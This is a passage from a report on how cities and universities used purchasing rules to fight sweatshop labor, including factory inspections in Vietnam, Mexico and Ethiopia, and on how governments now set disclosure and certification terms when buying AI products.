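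The ordinance also created an eleven-member advisory group. The mayor appoints five members, the supervisors appoint five, and the controller appoints one. Some seats are for people with experience in labor representation, public purchasing or human rights. The group reviews how the city enforces the law and recommends other goods to cover. San Francisco therefore had a standing body whose members could complain when officials lost interest, while North Olmsted's ban had depended on one mayor.

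According to The Nation's *San Francisco No Longer Sweat-Free*, city officials quietly issued five-year exemptions in late July, apparently of 2007, that covered 77 percent of the city's garment contracts. The city completed its contract with its monitor, the Worker Rights Consortium, only afterwards. If exempted suppliers did not disclose their factories, the consortium would have little to inspect.

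The supervisors changed the law that November to let the city choose the bidder that complied most fully when no bid met every requirement, provided its price was no more than 15 percent above the lowest bid. The contract could run for two years, with a possible third if the supplier improved, and had to include a plan for fixing the remaining problems. This was a sensible change, because a supplier that named its factories but fell short on wages could now beat one that failed on both. Under the original rule, neither supplier qualified, and the city's alternative was to exempt them.

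The 2007 changes also relaxed the ban on compulsory overtime, allowing a factory to require more than 48 hours a week if national law and a union contract permitted it. In 2010 the supervisors extended enforcement to textiles such as sheets, towels and blankets.

### A factory in Vietnam

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' list of monitoring reports has 12 entries from 2010 to 2025, covering 11 factories in seven countries. Four of the factories are in the Dominican Republic and two are in Honduras, including Alamode. The others are in Mexico, Indonesia, Myanmar, Vietnam and Haiti. The list leaves out a 2013 inspection of SMC, a Dominican shirt factory with about 230 employees, described in the Worker Rights Consortium's *WRC Assessment re SMC Dominican Republic* (2013). It does include the follow-up from more than five years later, the Consortium's *SMC, S.A. (Dominican Republic) Findings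 and Recommendations* (2019). At this pace, inspectors visit few factories, and they visit them rarely.

The fullest record of what an inspection can achieve comes from Dong Thanh, a factory in central Vietnam with 226 workers. Los Angeles buys uniforms from the dealer Galls, and San Francisco from the dealer Banner. Both dealers buy from the brand 5.11 Tactical, which hires Dong Thanh. The monitor could trace this chain because both cities had collected the factory's name from their suppliers.

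The consortium first investigated Dong Thanh in 2019 for San Francisco. Its staff interviewed workers both inside the factory and at places the workers chose, questioned managers, and checked company records. An industrial hygienist, a specialist in workplace hazards, examined the building. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Dong Thanh Garment Joint Stock Co. (Vietnam) Updated Findings and Recommendations* (2025) recounts what they found:

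- Some exits were locked or blocked, and cutting blades and fans had no guards.
- A few workers had done 40 or even 60 hours of overtime in a month, when the legal limit was 30.
- Workers who took more than two days of approved sick leave lost their whole monthly attendance bonus.
- Managers and office staff held all the leading posts in the workers' union.
- The factory paid the Vietnamese minimum wage, but that came to only 92 cents an hour with regular allowances, against San Francisco's standard of $1.10.

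Between February and July 2020, the factory sent the monitor detailed plans to correct these problems, with photographs of work already done. It introduced two 15-minute breaks a day. It later more than doubled the attendance bonus and stopped taking the whole bonus away from workers who fell ill. When the monitor returned in 2025, the machines had guards and the exit aisles were clear.

Other gains had not lasted. Managers were running the union again, and wages had fallen back below the cities' standard. About a quarter of the workforce earned $159 a month, the legal minimum for unskilled garment work, although the minimum for a sewing machine operator was about $170. Employees on two sewing lines worked through their breaks. Several toilets needed a bucket of water to flush, and part of the sewing department had less than half the light that Vietnamese law requires.

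The inspection very likely caused the improvements, since they began within months and closely matched its recommendations. The monitor was judging the results of its own work, but the successes it reported are more believable because it also reported so much backsliding. The backsliding also shows that a single inspection is not enough. The consortium asked for a new correction plan with deadlines and did not recommend that either city drop the supplier.

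### When a supplier refuses

Dong Thanh let the inspectors in, but other factories did not. The uniform maker Propper kept the consortium out of its factories during several investigations, according to the Worker Rights Consortium (2020). Los Angeles asked Propper to cooperate, as its ordinance requires, but Propper still refused. It is unclear whether the city ever withheld a payment, but Propper's repeated refusals suggest it did not expect to lose much. Rodriguez's prediction was partly right on this point.

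A monitor can still learn a good deal from outside a factory. Fechheimer, a uniform supplier, had disclosed to San Francisco that it used the Popular Garment factory in Myanmar. The Worker Rights Consortium was also monitoring the factory for universities, according to its *WRC Report re Popular Garment Myanmar* (2020). Its investigators met workers away from the premises, obtained company documents from them, and reported involuntary overtime among other violations. The findings were preliminary because the investigators were still asking management for its side.

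A factory in Haiti fired union leaders en masse. The San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement's *Sweatfree Procurement Advisory Group (SPAG) Minutes from September 11, 2025, meeting* (2025) records an update from the consortium's Ben Hensler. One customer, Workwear Outfitters, had stopped using the factory and so had given up its own leverage over it. Another, Cintas, was unwilling to make the factory rehire the leaders, and they had not got their jobs back.

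Hensler also described a factory in Ethiopia that made uniforms for San Francisco's public health and animal care departments. Its workers earned 3.5 cents an hour, the lowest pay the consortium had found outside prisons. They also faced unpaid and forced overtime, abuse, and heat that made some faint. The pay was legal because Ethiopia has no minimum wage, but it was a tenth of what San Francisco requires. The monitor could count the pay rate as a violation only because the city has its own wage standard. The consortium had sent its findings to the factory and planned to approach the brands next. The city's contract for the uniforms runs until January 31, 2027.

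Neither city appears to have ended a contract because of the monitor's findings. The campaigners wanted suppliers to correct violations rather than lose their contracts, but some suppliers refused to correct them. Each time a supplier refuses and keeps its contract, the threat of cancellation becomes less convincing.

When the consortium returned to San Francisco under a new contract in November 2022, it adopted the complaint-based approach that Los Angeles already used, according to the San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement's *Advisory Group Minutes* (2023). The consortium studies the factory lists, decides where to concentrate, and works through local groups that know the workers. This is a better use of a small budget than random visits, and workers can describe abuses that false time cards conceal. It works less well where workers are too frightened to talk or where no local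 group exists, and conditions may be worst in those factories.

### Prices, bidders and the 2025 rewrite

By 2025 San Francisco officials worried that the city's many contract rules were deterring suppliers. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 192-25* (2025), which rewrote the sweatfree law along with several others, states that limits on competition could raise contract costs by as much as 20 percent. It also reports that nearly half of the purchasing office's invitations to suppliers in fiscal 2023 drew one response or none.

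Neither figure is much evidence about the effects of the sweatshop rule. The 20 percent figure comes from studies of a different San Francisco rule, which barred companies based in 30 states because of those states' laws on gay rights, abortion and voting. That rule excluded most of the country, so it was bound to reduce competition more than a rule about factory conditions. The figure for responses covers all kinds of purchases. Uniform contracts did attract few bidders, but members of the advisory group attributed this to the city's requirement that suppliers have a storefront or be able to customize garments, which few companies could meet. One member, Coyote Marin, suggested changing that requirement and keeping the oversight.

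The burden on small suppliers is a more persuasive objection. Contracts of $200,000 or less made up 59 percent of the city's contracts over five years but only 1.8 percent of its spending. A shop selling the city $30,000 of T-shirts has little profit to spend on tracing factories on three continents. The supervisors responded by raising the threshold, and the City and County of San Francisco has told suppliers that from January 2026 the sweatfree rules apply only to contracts of $230,000 or more. The rules still cover small orders placed under a contract that meets the threshold.

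Other changes weakened the law more. It no longer covers sheets and towels, or protective clothing such as firefighters' gear and medical gowns. Suppliers have to provide their factory lists only when the city asks. Officials can waive the rules if only one qualified company bids, or if complying would cost too much. The city may still hire an outside monitor but no longer has to. It can draw up a list of approved brands and treat any dealer that uses them as compliant. That would save dealers a lot of work, but Dong Thanh's record suggests that the city would have to keep checking the approved brands' factories.

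The original proposal went further and would have abolished the advisory group, dropped the wage standard and let the whole law expire in 2035. Supervisor Rafael Mandelman, its lead sponsor, thought the city's labor office could do the group's work, according to a member quoted in the San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement's *Advisory Group Minutes* (2025). The group's members objected, and one of them, Jason Oringer, urged colleagues to cite the Ethiopian factory as a reason to keep the wage standard. The final version kept the group and the wage standard and appears to have dropped the expiry date.

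Both programs still operate. The consortium described itself as the monitor for both cities in September 2025, and Los Angeles still has the sweatfree rules in its administrative code. Advocates at Jobs to Move America have since described new Los Angeles measures on forced labor and vehicle purchasing as building on the ordinance. In San Francisco, Hensler attended the advisory group's meeting in January 2026, three months after his organization's contract was due to end, so the city has probably renewed it. The San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement's *Sweatfree Procurement Advisory Group (SPAG) Minutes from January 8, 2026, meeting* (2026) show that members were already discussing bringing textiles back under the law.

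## Universities, the purchasing consortium and Madison: buying together

Los Angeles was spending only about $3 million a year on clothing when it passed its sweatshop law, and a large brand could easily afford to lose that account. Inspecting a factory also costs the same however little the buyer spends there. SweatFree Communities' *Sweatfree Procurement Forum for Purchasing Officials* (2009) put the cost of a full investigation, with worker interviews and a written report, at $12,000 to $15,000. If North Olmsted spent around $315,000 a year on clothing, investigating one factory would have cost 4 to 5 percent of that.

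Buyers supplied by the same factory can share costs and approach the brand together. Universities tried this before cities did and had more success.

### A license to use the name

A university can influence how clothing is made even if it doesn't buy the clothing. A company that wants to sell a Michigan sweatshirt must pay the University of Michigan for a license to use its name. The university can write a code of conduct into the license and hold the company responsible for the factories it hires. By one estimate, college clothing was worth about $2.5 billion a year to Nike, Reebok and other license holders in the early 2000s.

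The Worker Rights Consortium, the monitor that Los Angeles and San Francisco later used, began in 2000 as a way for universities to enforce these codes together. Member universities require license holders to accept standards on wages, safety and the right to organize, and to disclose the address of every factory, including those of subcontractors. The universities share one staff of investigators. More than 150 universities were using the monitor when SweatFree Communities proposed a version for cities and states.

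The monitor starts from workers' complaints and investigates what the workers consider most urgent. It doesn't certify factories as free of violations, because a code that requires obedience to all labor laws contains thousands of rules and private investigators can't compel documents or testimony.

### The strike at Kukdong

The first factory the monitor investigated was Kukdong, a Korean-owned plant in Atlixco, Mexico, that had about 900 workers and made clothes for Nike and Reebok. In December 1999 Kukdong had signed a contract with the local branch of the CROC, a national union federation, although most of the workers did not support it. The contract gave them nothing that Mexican law didn't already require.

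Workers complained that the cafeteria served rancid meat, that supervisors hit them and that they were paid less than the legal minimum for sewing. On January 3, 2001, managers fired five supervisors who were leading a drive for a new union. Most of the workforce went on strike on January 9 and occupied the factory yard. Two days later, several hundred riot police forced them out under a court order. Witnesses described beatings, but Kukdong and the CROC denied that anyone was hurt. On January 13, Kukdong agreed in writing to take back everyone who wanted to return. It then turned away many people it identified as strikers and made others sign loyalty pledges to the CROC.

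Disclosure of factory addresses made the Kukdong strike a matter for American universities, because anyone who heard about it could find out whose names were on the sweatshirts. The factory was sewing Nike sweatshirts for at least 14 major universities, according to the Maquila Solidarity Network's *Two Independent Reports Confirm that Mexican Nike Workers' Rights Violated* (2001), so those universities' codes applied to it.

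Four workers filed a written complaint with the monitor on January 18. That week, Mark Barenberg, the law professor who defended New York City's uniform law, led a delegation to Mexico. The delegation interviewed managers, union officers, local officials and about 30 workers, some at the factory and others in their home villages. Managers admitted that the factory had employed children aged 13 to 15 for nine or ten hours a day. They said about half the workforce had returned, but the delegation saw at most 250 people.

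The Worker Rights Consortium's *WRC Investigation re Complaint Against Kukdong (Mexico)* (2001) appeared on January 24, six days after the complaint. It urged universities to contact Nike, Reebok and Kukdong immediately and press for the strikers and the five supervisors to get their jobs back. It also asked the two brands to keep placing orders, because the workers would be worse off if the brands were to "cut and run".

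Nike and Reebok were slow to intervene forcefully, but by mid-February they were pressing Kukdong to rehire the strikers, and the factory largely stopped turning them away. In June the Worker Rights Consortium reported that about two-thirds of the strikers were back, including two of the five supervisors. The lowest wage had risen from 38 to 43 pesos a day. Most sewing operators earned at least 48 pesos, but some still earned less than their legal minimum of 46.3 pesos, about $5. Lunches and toilets had improved. Supervisors still verbally abused workers, and the factory still failed to grant sick leave and maternity leave as the law required. In September 2001 the factory, by then renamed Mex Mode, signed a contract with an independent union that the workers had formed.

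### Why Nike and Kukdong gave way

The monitor credited the universities with an "effective role" in getting the brands to act. *Sweatshop worker credits "U" for better working conditions* (Schrader, 2001) reports that Marcela Muñoz Tepepa, a seamstress who had helped start the strike, told students at the University of Michigan the same thing that December. The timing supports both accounts, although the monitor was assessing its own members and Muñoz was speaking to her hosts. Kukdong kept turning strikers away for weeks after promising to rehire them, and largely stopped only when the brands intervened.

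The universities did this without buying anything from Kukdong, and the monitor did not ask them to cancel Nike's licenses. Nike may have cared more about its reputation than about the licenses. It was already a leading target of anti-sweatshop campaigns, and three days after the January report, the New York Times ran the headline "Rights Group Scores Success With Nike". Reebok intervened too, although the monitor's reports link only Nike's orders to university licenses. That suggests publicity was enough to make a brand act, but the International Labor Rights Fund's *ILRF Commissions Investigation of Mexican Factory* (2001) described both brands' sweatshirts as collegiate, so Reebok may also have had licenses to protect.

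The workers probably mattered most. Without their strike, the universities would have had no complaint to act on. The strike also left Kukdong short of labor. Its general manager told the delegation that he had enough orders for a full workforce and urgently wanted to recruit, so taking back trained workers was in the factory's interest.

The Worker Rights Consortium's *Factory* (2024) records that, after these improvements, the monitor opened another inquiry in 2008 into allegations of violence and intimidation inside the plant. In 2022 it found that Mex Mode had violated the rights of a newly formed independent union, which suggests that the 2001 union had either disappeared or lost its independence. The factory had corrected those violations by January 2024. Nike was still one of its key buyers, so the universities could still contact Nike about conditions there.

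### A consortium for cities and states

Campaigners set up a similar organization for governments, the Sweatfree Purchasing Consortium. Its steering committee formed in March 2007, and the consortium opened in May 2010. The International Labor Rights Forum's *People Power Creates Purchasing Power for Decent Work* celebrated the campaigns behind the consortium's founding members, which included the states of Maine, New York, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and cities such as Austin, Milwaukee and San Francisco. By late October, four states and eight cities had joined (Sweatfree Purchasing Consortium, 2010).

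To join the consortium, a government had to have a sweatfree policy or be working toward one. According to SweatFree Communities' *Ending Taxpayer Support for Sweatshops*, it also had to require factory addresses from its vendors, or commit to doing so, and share them with the group. The first year's dues were $500.

Factory addresses were the most useful information members could share. Austin and San Francisco might buy from different dealers whose shirts came from one factory in Honduras, and neither would know it without a common list. The purchasing consortium approved a contract for an online database in 2010 and expected to have it within a year. Planners wanted officials to be able to search it by factory, manufacturer or type of uniform, and to comment on their suppliers. But the database would depend on the forms that vendors filled in, and Austin had already found that some bidders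 left them incomplete. Its officials wanted to know whether other governments rejected such bids or accepted them.

The members also needed a common standard, since a factory cannot easily follow a dozen definitions of a living wage. Robert Stumberg, the Georgetown professor who had worked on the Burma case, drafted a model policy for them with two students, according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *The Sweatfree Purchasing Consortium Adopts a New Model Policy*.

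According to the Carnegie Council, the larger aim was to match governments with a set of sweatfree factories. Bjorn Claeson, who was organizing the group, told purchasing officials in 2009 that there were "precious few" such suppliers. A monitor would have to improve existing factories gradually, and perhaps grade them.

### What a 1 percent levy would buy

The original plan was to pay for this work with a levy. When Portland, Oregon, agreed to join in 2007, it was spending about $2 million a year on uniforms and other clothing, and it promised 1 percent of that, or $20,000. McIntosh (2007) reported that the group would start work once its members' combined purchases reached $100 million a year, and that they were then at about a tenth of that amount. Two years later, governments with $15 million of purchases had committed to join.

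The table shows how much a 1 percent levy would raise at each size and how many full investigations it would pay for at $12,000 to $15,000 each.

| Purchases covered | Levy per year | Full investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Portland alone, $2 million | $20,000 | 1 |
| Pledged in 2007, about $10 million | $100,000 | 6 to 8 |
| Pledged in 2009, $15 million | $150,000 | 10 to 12 |
| Planned pool, $100 million | $1 million | 66 to 83 |

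These numbers are optimistic because they don't include the cost of staff, return visits or telling workers how to complain. Still, $1 million would have paid for a serious program, but at the pace of 2007 to 2009, the pledges would not have reached $100 million until the 2040s.

The target was only about 1 percent of the roughly $10 billion that campaigners estimate American governments spend on clothing each year. The federal government spends $4 billion of that, mostly on military clothing made in the United States. States and local governments spend the remaining $6 billion or so, more than twice the estimated value of college clothing. Governments therefore spent enough to influence the industry, but they bought separately, often through dealers and from brands that few voters could name.

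The levy would add only 30 cents to the cost of a $30 pair of overalls. But if some cities paid to improve conditions at a factory they all used, a city that paid nothing would benefit too, so each had a reason to wait for others to pay first.

The members eventually paid dues. Twelve governments paying $500 each would raise $6,000, half the price of the cheapest full investigation. The organizers hoped to raise more from a fee on a joint clothing contract and from the U.S. Department of Labor. Pennsylvania signed a contract for factory monitoring, *Sweatfree Monitoring Services* (2010), with the Center for Reflection, Education and Action in Connecticut. The contract ran until November 2012 and set the terms on which public bodies could order inspections, but inspections took place only if someone ordered and paid for them.

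### Madison's cooperative contract

Madison, Wisconsin, passed its own sweatshop ordinance unanimously in October 2005. Liana Dalton, a student who helped write it, told The Badger Herald (2005) that the law would mean nothing without enforcement. Five years later, Carol Bracewell of the city's advisory committee said the committee was struggling to carry out the ordinance, partly because vendors would not fill in the disclosure forms. She raised the problem with Donnie Hodge, the president of Knights Apparel, then the largest supplier of college clothing. He replied that a customer who was serious about requiring the information would get it, and advised making disclosure a condition of bidding.

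In spring 2014 Madison launched a cooperative contract that followed much of this advice. The city had chosen a uniform vendor through open competition, and any public agency in the country could buy from that vendor on the same terms. Such contracts often let a city bypass its own purchasing conditions, but Madison's could extend conditions to cities that had none, much as AI buyers now share contract terms.

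The terms, as described in The Nation's *How Local Governments Are Using Their Purchasing Power to End Sweatshop Labor*, were more practical than those of most ordinances:

- The vendor had to disclose its supply chain in detail. If it could not name every factory at first, it had to disclose more each year.
- A panel of city representatives and international labor experts reviewed the vendor's performance.
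- The vendor had to pay for independent monitoring of factories where violations were likely, but the money went through the city, so that the vendor could not hire a friendly inspector.
- The city also looked at whether suppliers educated workers about their rights and gave them a way to complain, and at safety in high-risk countries such as Bangladesh.

The rising disclosure requirement would have helped Olympia, whose staff did not know how to handle partial answers. But the contract had no firm living-wage standard like the one that let San Francisco's monitor treat the Ethiopian factory's pay as a violation.

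Probably few governments used the contract. The International Labor Rights Forum promoted it and gave campaigners a sample letter to send to purchasing officers, but named no city or state that had joined. If none did, the vendor was accepting all these duties for Madison's orders alone.

### What became of them

The purchasing consortium ran short of money just as Madison's contract began. ProPublica's *Sweatfree Purchasing Consortium Inc*, a record of the consortium's tax filings, shows that revenue fell from $58,614 in the year to June 2013 to $7,670 in the next. The lower amount would have covered about half the cost of one investigation. The only person on the payroll that year was a bookkeeper, who earned $4,375. By 2017, revenue had fallen to $3,500.

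The consortium probably never paid for a factory inspection. Its description on GreatNonprofits lists webinars, conferences, a supply-chain database and a library of policies, all much cheaper than sending investigators to Bangladesh. It still existed on paper in 2024, when it filed the electronic postcard that the IRS accepts from very small charities, according to Cause IQ's *Sweatfree Purchasing Consortium*.

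Madison's ordinance has lasted longer than North Olmsted's did in practice. In April 2024 the city still had a Committee on Sweatfree Purchases, which had to report to the council every year (City of Madison's *Sweatfree Purchases, Committee on* (2024)). But the template in the City of Madison's *Request for Proposals* has only one short paragraph on the sweatshop policy. By contrast, under the same template, a contractor that has not filed its affirmative action plan or an exemption form does not get paid. The City of Madison's *Vendor's Guide* (2025) explains the affirmative action rule at length but does not mention the sweatshop ordinance or the cooperative contract. The contract has most likely expired.

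No factory is known to have improved because of the purchasing consortium or Madison's contract. Shared public buying came closest to success at the Dong Thanh factory in Vietnam, which supplied both Los Angeles and San Francisco. But the factory's first improvements followed an inspection for San Francisco alone.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison, in the same city, had a much easier time. In March 2014 it told license holders with suppliers in Bangladesh to join the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which brands had signed after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed 1,134 people (Lucas, 2014, *UW pursues improvements for Bangladeshi workers*). The university did not have to fund inspectors or recruit other buyers, because the companies in the Accord paid for the Accord's work. Products with the university's name now come from about 2,500 factories in 34 countries (University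 of Wisconsin–Madison, *Social Responsibility*).

### How much of a factory a buyer needs

Some improvements, such as higher wages, depend on the buyer's share of a factory's output. A worker may sew for several brands in a week, and the factory can't easily pay more for one brand's shirts. A guard on a cutting machine, however, protects whoever uses it, whichever customer asked for it.

Knights Apparel avoided the problem by devoting a whole factory to college clothing. It opened Alta Gracia in the Dominican Republic in 2010, with about 150 unionized workers and wages almost three and a half times the legal minimum. The Worker Rights Consortium calculated the wage and monitored the factory. Hodge said the extra pay raised the total cost of a garment by 10 percent. Knights accepted a lower profit and sold the shirts for $18, about the same price as similar shirts in college bookstores.

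Hodge explained that the plan worked only because Knights took all of the factory's output. If Knights had taken 20 percent and the other customers had refused to pay more, the workers would not have received the living wage unless Knights covered the whole raise, which would have increased its costs by about 50 percent instead of 10. A city that buys a few hundred shirts from a large factory would face a far larger increase, so pooling orders matters more for wages than for safety.

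Alta Gracia started because a company decided to start it and students would pay for the cause, and it accounted for less than a tenth of Knights's production. Hodge also wanted to sell to governments, but when he offered to on a call with the purchasing consortium's members, Carmen Herrera of San Francisco said that the city required its vendors to be local and mainly used two. Knights would have to persuade one of those vendors to stock its shirts before it could sell any to the city.

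## San José and the GovAI Coalition: the terms cities and states set for AI

Cities organized much faster over buying AI than they had over buying uniforms. San José, in California's Silicon Valley, had been asking companies how their AI products handled privacy and data, but the companies were reluctant to answer. Its privacy staff talked to other governments and found they had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, and the group became the GovAI Coalition. The coalition had more than 150 local, county and state agencies as members when it published its first documents in March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that by spring 2026 it had more than 600 public bodies as members and that more than 50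 vendors took part in its activities.

The Sweatfree Purchasing Consortium had far fewer members than the GovAI Coalition, but it admitted only governments that had a sweatfree policy or were working toward one. The coalition invites agencies to "borrow, edit, and adopt" its documents as they like, so its membership count doesn't show how many governments impose its terms. A better measure is the number of public bodies that use its main form, the AI FactSheet, which is about 300.

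### What the coalition asks of vendors

The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions about one AI system for the vendor to answer. The coalition keeps completed forms in a registry that buyers can search. In practice, a vendor must submit a FactSheet before it can join the coalition or sell to member agencies. The coalition's other main purchasing document, the Vendor Agreement, is a set of clauses that a city can attach to its contract.

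The table sorts the main items in both documents into product conditions and company-wide conditions. The last column covers the case of a vendor that has built its product on another company's model.

| Item | What the vendor has to tell or do | Type | Does it reach the developer behind the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview, purpose and intended domain | Describe what the system does and where to use it | Product | No |
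| Training data | Explain how the system was trained and on what data | Product | Only if the vendor can find out |
| Performance | Give the measures used and the results | Product | No |
| Operating conditions | Say how the vendor tested the system and where it works badly | Product | No |
| Fairness, robustness and explainability | Describe the steps taken | Product | Only if the vendor can find out |
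| Independent evaluations | Report any outside tests | Product | Only if the developer shares its results |
| Responsible AI strategy | Share information about how the organization governs its AI | Company-wide | No |
| Incident response plan (Vendor Agreement) | Prepare for failures of the AI | Product | No |
| Repair of incidents (Vendor Agreement) | Fix what goes wrong | Product | No |
| Monitoring and audit (Vendor Agreement) | Give the city a way to check performance | Product | No |

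Only the question about strategy covers the whole company, and a vendor can answer it with a link to its website. None of these items covers whether a developer protects its models' weights or tests whether its models would help users with weapons. The coalition wrote the documents for cities worried about biased or unreliable tools, and they are better suited to addressing those concerns.

Suppose a city buys a chatbot for building permits from a ten-person firm that runs it on an OpenAI model. The city has no contract with OpenAI. The firm can list the city web pages it loaded into the chatbot, but it can't say what OpenAI trained the model on or inspect OpenAI's security. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the Vendor Agreement requires the firm to fix it, but the firm can only add a filter or switch to another model.

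The firm at least knows whose model it uses, because it pays for it, while North Olmsted's uniform dealer might not have known which factory sewed the shirts. Several people Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed suggested that the FactSheet should let vendors pick from a list of common models, since "everyone is using GPT". With such a list, cities could see which few developers they all depend on and question each one once, instead of asking hundreds of resellers who don't know the answers.

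### What the vendors wrote

Kuehnert and colleagues read the 39 FactSheets that the coalition had received by October 2025. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

Vendors did best at describing what their tools were for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, including one that wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 vendors reported no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Some of the others gave a number that nobody could interpret, such as 90 percent accuracy in the vendor's own tests. No vendor used a public set of test questions, so a city could not compare two products.

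Many vendors left the question about responsible AI strategy blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress. It was the only question on the form about the company as a whole, and the closest to a question about developer safety practices.

The coalition mostly checks that a form is complete, not that its answers are accurate. Pittsburgh's finance department treated its sweatshop certificates the same way. But the FactSheet is harder to sign without thinking, because a vendor has to write answers and a buyer who reads them can see when they are vague.

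To find out why the answers were so thin, the team also interviewed nine people at vendors and ten in government. Vendors treated the form as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes many of the answers. They also worried that competitors would use public records requests to get anything they told a government. "The things I wouldn't want to put would be our methods," one said. Vendors that had built on someone else's model often did not have the information. A city that threatened to reject incomplete forms might get fuller answers, but only from vendors that have the information.

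These scores measure what vendors will put in writing, and some vendors tell their customers more in private. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave honest, imperfect answers because it trusted the city not to use them as a "gotcha". Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works as the start of a conversation and advise the coalition not to certify products based on it alone. The researchers had volunteered with the coalition throughout the project, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh.

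The advice is sound for product questions, because a city can test a vague accuracy claim in its own trial. It helps less with questions about a developer's security or its tests for dangerous abilities, because a reseller may not know the answers, however long the city discusses them with it.

### Purchases that skip the questions

Many AI tools reach city staff without anyone sending the vendor a form. The best evidence comes from interviews that Johnson and colleagues conducted between December 2023 and June 2024, when the coalition's documents were new. The researchers began with contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in other cities, and seven of the eight cities invited took part. The seven cities came from every region of the country, but large cities were overrepresented and most of the employees interviewed worked in technology departments. Staff in smaller cities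 felt further behind, so the typical American town probably has less control over its AI than these seven cities did.

Besides purchases by card or cooperative contract, the employees described several ways that cities get AI without making a purchase. Staff can sign up for free tools, as one employee did with a transcription service that could have exposed residents' information. Companies also give AI away. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already has under contract, and employees in several cities struggled to turn these features off. Sweatshop bans had less trouble of this kind because police departments generally have to buy their uniforms.

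Three of the seven cities had responded with a separate AI review, run by technology staff, which could also cover free tools. San José's City Privacy Office runs such a review for technology purchases that involve AI. Reviews are most reliable where every purchase goes through one system. One employee was fairly confident of catching any AI because their city had such a system, while an IT director in a city with independent departments often learned of a tool only after someone had bought it.

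### Why cities felt weak

When the cities did ask questions, many vendors refused to answer. Some claimed that the FactSheet would reveal their intellectual property. Others would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data or how accurate their systems were for different groups of residents. City employees also had trouble judging the answers they got. A privacy specialist whose department asked for a standard statistical measure wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Olympia's staff had faced the same problem with factories' answers about wages.

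A city's bargaining power also depended on whether its reviewers could block a purchase. A technology director whom Johnson and colleagues call Rebecca worked in a medium-sized city with a policy that no AI purchase could go ahead without a review. When a vendor called basic performance figures "proprietary", Rebecca turned the product down. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and purchases often went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Rebecca's decision kept the product out but did not make the vendor disclose anything. North Olmsted also managed only to keep a product out, in its case police patches.

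That evidence is now more than two years old. The coalition has quadrupled in size since March 2024, and vendors may be more willing to answer a question that hundreds of governments ask. The 39 FactSheets suggest that vendors answer more often but still don't say much.

### What state contracts contain

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classed 77 percent of their provisions as standard boilerplate. Only 5.3 percent of the provisions covered transparency, 3.0 percent covered cybersecurity, and 2.4 percent covered fairness and accountability.

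These percentages are less informative than they look, because contracts contain many clauses on payment, insurance and notices, and one well-written clause on outside audit could do more than ten vague ones on fairness. The share of contracts with any enforceable term on each subject would be a better measure.

The federation's point about time is stronger. Some of the contracts run for a decade or more, so a city or state that leaves out a safety term may wait years for another chance to add one. San José's tender for a citywide chatbot provided for two years and five one-year extensions, according to HigherGov's *Enterprise Generative AI Chatbot Solution*. The most capable models in the seventh year will probably be very different from those in the first.

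In the same tender, San José required vendors to follow its Wage Theft Prevention Policy, a condition on how they treat their workers that has nothing to do with whether the chatbot works. A condition on how the model's developer tests its models would be more closely related to what the city is buying.

The federation recommends that states adopt standard clauses that follow the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and review risky purchases more closely than safe ones, as San José and Colorado do. It also recommends that states require vendors to complete a fact sheet before they can win or renew a contract. This requirement would reach many vendors that now ignore the fact sheet, but a compulsory fact sheet can be as meaningless as a voluntary one unless the state decides which answers disqualify a bidder. The requirement would be most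 useful in cooperative contracts, which could spread good terms to many governments as easily as they can lock them into the poor terms the federation warns about.

### California's certificate

California has started work on a certificate for AI vendors and already requires them to disclose that they are using the technology. The California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300*, part of the state's contracting manual, requires every written invitation to bidders to include a clause on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Bidders must notify the state if they will supply generative AI or use it on the job, including AI from third parties, according to the department's *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025). Officials therefore learn which contracts involve generative AI, but not whether its developer took any precautions.

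California Governor Gavin Newsom went further on March 30, 2026. *Executive Order N-5-26* gave two state departments 120 days, until July 28, to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would "attest to and explain" their policies for protecting public safety and preventing misuse of their technology. The order lists illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties. The list is open-ended, so the departments could add protection against cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the order doesn't require them to.

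The certificate could be better than Pittsburgh's because a company would have to explain its safeguards as well as sign. It also seems to cover the whole company, since it concerns a company's policies and not only the product on offer. However, the order does not provide for checking the explanations. It also covers companies "seeking to do business with the state", so if a reseller bids, the reseller signs and the developer may never see the form.

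Lawyers disagreed about how much the order changed. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) told clients that it established new requirements for contractors. DLA Piper (2026) said that companies would face no binding duties until the recommendations became part of state contracts, and Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) called it "legally modest". The text supports DLA Piper and Ropes & Gray, because it asks only for recommendations on certifications that "may" go into contracts. The order also does not change existing contracts, as Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) points out. By early December 2026, four months after the deadline, the state did not appear to have started using any such certification.

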